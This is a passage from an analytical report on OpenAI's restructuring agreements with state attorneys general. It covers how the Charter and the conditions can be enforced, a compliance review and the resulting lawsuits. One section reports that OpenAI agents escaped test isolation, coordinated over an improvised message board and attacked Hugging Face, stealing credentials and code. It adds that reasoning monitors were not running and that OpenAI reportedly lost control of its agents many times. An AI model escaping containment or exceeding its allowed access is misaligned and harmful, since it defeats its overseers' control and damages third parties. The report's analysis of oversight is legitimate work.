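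The attorneys general did better on the Charter than Whitmer had expected. The agreements require OpenAI to adopt it as "the principles the PBC will use to execute" its mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this requirement one of the "key concessions". The December 2024 plan had not mentioned the Charter, and people had generally assumed that OpenAI would drop or weaken its stop-and-assist commitment, the promise to help a safety-conscious rival that nears AGI first.

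80,000 Hours wrote in its summary of the interview that the Charter, including the stop-and-assist commitment, "remains binding". The coalition welcomed OpenAI's renewed commitment but said the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which does not include it. Whitmer told Wiblin that he would have loved to see some of the Charter in the certificate.

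The coalition's reading is more accurate, although the agreements give the Charter some force. The company would clearly break a condition by renouncing the Charter. But if it kept the Charter and went on competing with a rival that qualified for help, an attorney general would have to argue that adopting a set of principles means following each of them.

The promise is also vague. As first published in 2018, the Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements and said a typical trigger might be a rival's "better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI could dispute both whether a rival had that chance and whether the rival was committed to safety. In November 2025 the coalition asked OpenAI to explain how it would carry out the promise.

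The Charter may be more useful as a guide to what the mission means. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI described its mission as ensuring that AI "benefits everyone" as it advances, and said it was building AI to help people solve hard problems. The coalition warned that under this description, making useful products could count as the whole mission. The Charter's stop-and-assist commitment makes that reading hard to defend, because it could require OpenAI to let someone else build AGI. But the Charter also lists technical leadership among its principles, so OpenAI can cite that principle as a reason to stay at the frontier.

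### Whitmer's three comparisons

Whitmer judged the outcome differently depending on what he compared it with. He had "no doubt" that it was better than the December 2024 plan. He also saw a reasonable case that it improved on the old structure as it had worked in practice. A year earlier it had been unclear whether the attorneys general were supervising OpenAI as a charity, and now they had specific conditions to enforce. But compared with what OpenAI "should have been", he called it "just a bad deal".

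Whitmer cautioned against judging the outcome only by comparing it with OpenAI's first plan. He said OpenAI might have opened with an extreme offer so that its critics would later celebrate a compromise, though he did not know whether it had. He also conceded that the founding vision might have been naive.

OpenAI defends ordinary shares as a way to raise the capital it needs and attract talented staff. Zitron reported that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion in 2025 and revenue of $13.07 billion, so investors had to cover much of the difference.

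Wiblin offered the strongest version of this argument. A director who trusts the SSC to stop dangerous releases, and who thinks OpenAI is at least as responsible as its rivals, would want OpenAI to remain a leading developer. Investors might refuse to supply hundreds of billions of dollars if a charity could take AGI away from them, and OpenAI would then fall behind companies with weaker safeguards. Giving up exclusive control of AGI while keeping a veto on safety could therefore be the best compromise. Wiblin was not convinced, because he thought OpenAI had not shown itself to be more responsible than Anthropic, and probably not more than Google.

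Whitmer said the trade might be fair if those assumptions were true. But OpenAI had seemed to have little trouble raising money or hiring under the old structure, and he had seen no evidence that much investment was waiting for the change. He acknowledged that he lacked the information to settle the question.

The Japanese investor SoftBank had put in $30 billion, with the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring did not go ahead. This supports OpenAI's claim that investors wanted a different structure, but it does not show that they would have refused to invest if the nonprofit had kept control of AGI. After OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would retain control, SoftBank's finance chief said that "nothing has really changed" for the firm.

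Whitmer also disagreed with OpenAI about how much staying ahead matters. He said the mission was to ensure that AGI is safe and benefits everyone, not "to be the first to AGI", and he was not convinced that OpenAI had to reach AGI first to fulfill that mission.

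## How the conditions can be enforced, and what happened in the first year

The agreements mainly give the attorneys general information about OpenAI and advance warning of certain changes. To force OpenAI to act, they still have to go to court. California sued in November 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, but it relied on laws that apply to any business.

### Meetings, warnings and reports

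Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General's Office, members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's staff twice a year. Senior company executives must be available four times a year, or more often if needed. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations" and its progress toward the mission.

Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that these meetings were a minimum, and that OpenAI would find it hard to refuse requests for more. His coalition thought the meetings might lead to closer supervision than before, even though the nonprofit now controls less of the business. The attorneys general could always question the charity, but now they meet with it regularly. The meetings are private, so the public cannot tell how often they happen or what anyone says.

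The nonprofit must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, including the sole right to appoint directors
- a move of either headquarters out of California

The notice must include all the material facts, and the 21 days do not start until it does. Bonta can object during that time, but he cannot veto the change. If OpenAI insisted on a change he thought unlawful, he would have about three weeks to prepare a case. The nonprofit must also tell him in advance about material changes to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum does not specify how far in advance.

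Bonta can hire outside experts to review the changes on this list at the nonprofit's expense. That would help his office assess a complicated merger, for example. But the nonprofit has to pay only for reviews of those changes, so Bonta could not use this provision to fund an investigation into a dangerous model.

At least once a year, the company must also publish a report demonstrating its progress toward the mission. Delaware law requires PBCs to report only to their shareholders, and only every other year. Whitmer promised to go through each of OpenAI's reports with "a fine-toothed comb".

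### What the attorneys general can ask a court to do

Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but it sets no penalty for a breach, so Bonta would have to ask the court for a remedy. A judge could plausibly order OpenAI to publish an overdue report or hand over a missing contract. Whitmer thinks the attorneys general could still challenge the recapitalization itself if OpenAI broke its promises. That would be much harder now that investors have put another $122 billion into the company.

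Jennings can sue the nonprofit's directors for breach of their duty to the public. According to Not for Private Gain, she could sue if they kept company directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. She would need evidence of the committee's reasons. The coalition therefore wants the attorneys general to make the SSC record its reasons for important decisions. Without records, directors could come up with a safety argument afterward for a decision they had made for money.

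California can also use SB 53, a state AI safety law that, among other things, penalizes developers for failing to follow their own published safety frameworks. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI earned every 40 minutes in 2025.

OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The older Preparedness Framework covers models OpenAI uses internally and calls for halting further development when a model reaches certain critical capabilities. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain called the newer framework a "watered-down version" because it leaves out the commitment to halt development and largely covers models released to outsiders. If only the newer framework counts under SB 53, the law gives California little power over what OpenAI does with a model before release.

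### Suits by shareholders

Shareholders can sue the directors on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. To sue a PBC's directors for neglecting its mission, shareholders must together own at least 2% of its shares. For OpenAI, that was about $10 billion of stock in October 2025 and about $17 billion at the March 2026 valuation.

If OpenAI goes public, the threshold will fall sharply, to the lower of 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. Many more investors could then sue. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. The nonprofit already owns more than enough shares to sue, but most of its directors would be suing themselves.

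Whitmer thinks the mission-only rule would help such a suit. If the company's directors released a model despite a serious warning, they could not defend themselves by saying they had balanced the risk against shareholders' interests. Minutes showing that they had weighed the cost of a delay would be evidence against them.

Wiblin pointed out that judges have no particular expertise in AI safety and would hear conflicting accounts of what was reasonable. He thought a court might feel more confident after something had gone badly wrong. Whitmer largely agreed, but said courts already handle disputes about very complicated technology, and Delaware's Court of Chancery is known for its expertise in corporate governance.

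A disaster would not prove that the directors had broken the rule, though, because they might have considered only the mission and still misjudged the risk. A suit that succeeds only after a disaster also comes too late for the people the disaster harmed, although the threat of a suit might make directors more careful.

### The five signs to watch

In November 2025, Whitmer's coalition listed five signs that OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously:

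1. Directors who sit on both boards take their separate duties seriously.
2. The nonprofit appoints a new, independent director with relevant expertise.
3. It appoints a chief executive who is independent of the company and qualified to oversee safety.
4. It gives the SSC full-time staff and expert consultants.
5. OpenAI tells the public more about how it is pursuing the mission.

Christiano's appointment met the second test, but the nonprofit still lacked a chief executive and any visible SSC staff. Outsiders can see little of how directors handle their two roles. Whitmer said it would be a good sign if the nonprofit overruled something the company wanted, and the two delays Kolter described in court come closest to that.

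OpenAI had not published its first mission report when the coalition reviewed the company's progress in September 2026. The coalition expected the report soon, because the recapitalization had closed the previous October. But the memorandum sets no date for the first report and specifies very little of what it must contain, so OpenAI could publish a list of achievements and argue that it had complied.

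The coalition wants the report to explain what OpenAI counts as a safety or security decision and when the SSC has intervened. It also asks for figures on the SSC's resources, the names of the directors OpenAI considers independent, and whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer. It wants OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's power over directors and the SSC's contractual rights will survive the approaching share offering.

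The coalition's review shows how little outsiders can check. The coalition assessed 20 commitments and rated five as met. It presumed that OpenAI was meeting eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. It thought OpenAI might be breaking three: the mission-only rule, the duty to give the nonprofit enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It rated OpenAI partially compliant on protecting teenagers and others from harm, and could not yet judge the remaining three.

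OpenAI has been more forthcoming about its models. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors work in a secure on-site environment, under rules on talking to employees, resolving disputes and publishing results. Their findings could reveal safety problems the SSC should know about. But the memorandum does not require these assessments, and they do not cover how the nonprofit oversees the company.

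### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 isolated from the internet and from one another. But models in training had found a way onto the internet about two months before the attack, according to Not For Private Gain, and by 12 May agents were communicating on an improvised message board.

OpenAI employees noticed the message board that month but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, they linked suspicious activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, stole internal credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realize its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

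The mission-only rule should have governed many of the decisions that led to the attack, such as how closely to monitor the agents and when to resume testing. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The coalition asked whether the company had considered only the mission. Commercial pressure may have contributed, but so may ordinary carelessness, which the rule does not prevent.

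It is also unclear whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the attack. Models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organizations' systems, but the coalition considered OpenAI's incident the most serious, partly because so many agents had worked together.

### How the states responded

OpenAI was already under scrutiny from other states in June 2026, when a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating its user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). After the Hugging Face attack, both states that had negotiated the agreements opened investigations. Bonta's office and the Delaware Department of Justice both subpoenaed OpenAI (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

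Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the company on 16 November, in the San Francisco court that the memorandum names for disputes. He alleged that OpenAI's internal culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A year earlier, he had said his negotiations ensured that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

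Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, after deliberately leaving out protections it builds into its public models. He also says OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test these models under strict control. By his account, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

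The complaint cites California's unfair-competition law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law. Neither law depends on a charity controlling OpenAI, so Bonta could probably have brought much the same case if OpenAI had carried out the December 2024 plan. He does not mention the memorandum or the SSC in his introduction. The memorandum did not prevent him from suing either, because it says its terms do not determine anyone's rights in other litigation.

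Bonta also sued the nonprofit, and if he wins an injunction against it, its directors, including those on the SSC, would have to obey. But the introduction to his complaint treats the two organizations as a single "OpenAI" and does not accuse the nonprofit's directors of neglecting their own duties.

He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. If that is true, the regular meetings had not given him the information he needed. He could also argue that OpenAI broke its promise to provide timely information about its operations, although OpenAI might reply that this promise covers only preparations for the meetings.

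Before the lawsuit, OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and published a technical report on it. In August it paused some training and testing of its Astra models until it could move the work to more secure systems, and promised to update its Preparedness Framework. It also urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the year since the agreements.

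### Musk's case

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with Altman, was also challenging the restructuring in federal court. Around the end of 2024, Jennings filed a brief in his case telling the court she was examining OpenAI's plans. When the attorneys general allowed the recapitalization, Musk's lawyer said the challenge would continue.

The case went to trial in 2026. By September it had not undone the recapitalization, and the nonprofit still controlled the company through its Class N shares. But the case did make more information public, because Kolter described the SSC's interventions under oath and OpenAI had to disclose documents about its leaders' business interests.

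Some of those documents concerned a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo personally owned shares in Cerebras. D'Angelo's stake is especially awkward because he was also on the SSC, and halting a model could reduce OpenAI's need for chips. The memorandum requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies but does not forbid such deals, and directors can step aside from decisions that affect their investments.

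### The critics' report card

A group separate from Whitmer's coalition wrote the report card. The coalition had written to Bonta in May 2026 about the overlap between the two boards. The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. That is reasonable, since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Some of the report card's claims about safety are less accurate.

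No clause in the memorandum requires the nonprofit to staff and resource the SSC properly. The nonprofit can ask the company for staff, but it doesn't have to. An attorney general could argue that directors who leave the committee without staff are neglecting their duty of care, but that would be harder to prove than a breach of an explicit requirement.

The report card also says that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. But in the report card's more detailed account, the closures span roughly two years, beginning with the Superalignment team in 2024, so some of them happened before the agreements existed.

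The claim that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is partly right. Fortune (2026) compared the nonprofit's filings and found that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in them. But the nonprofit's legal mission is the one in its certificate of incorporation, and the memorandum left that mission unchanged. The 2020 certificate's central promise, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, did not mention safety. The certificate added only that the nonprofit "may also" support efforts to develop the technology safely.

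Alnoor Ebrahim, a management scholar at Tufts University, told Fortune that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organization's mission explicitly mentions it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) notes that Anthropic, a rival developer that is also a PBC, promises in its certificate to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI". Anyone suing OpenAI's directors under the mission-only rule would first have to show that the mission includes safety. That should not be too difficult, because AGI that causes a catastrophe would not benefit all of humanity, and the Charter lists long-term safety among its principles. It would be harder to show how much risk the mission allows.
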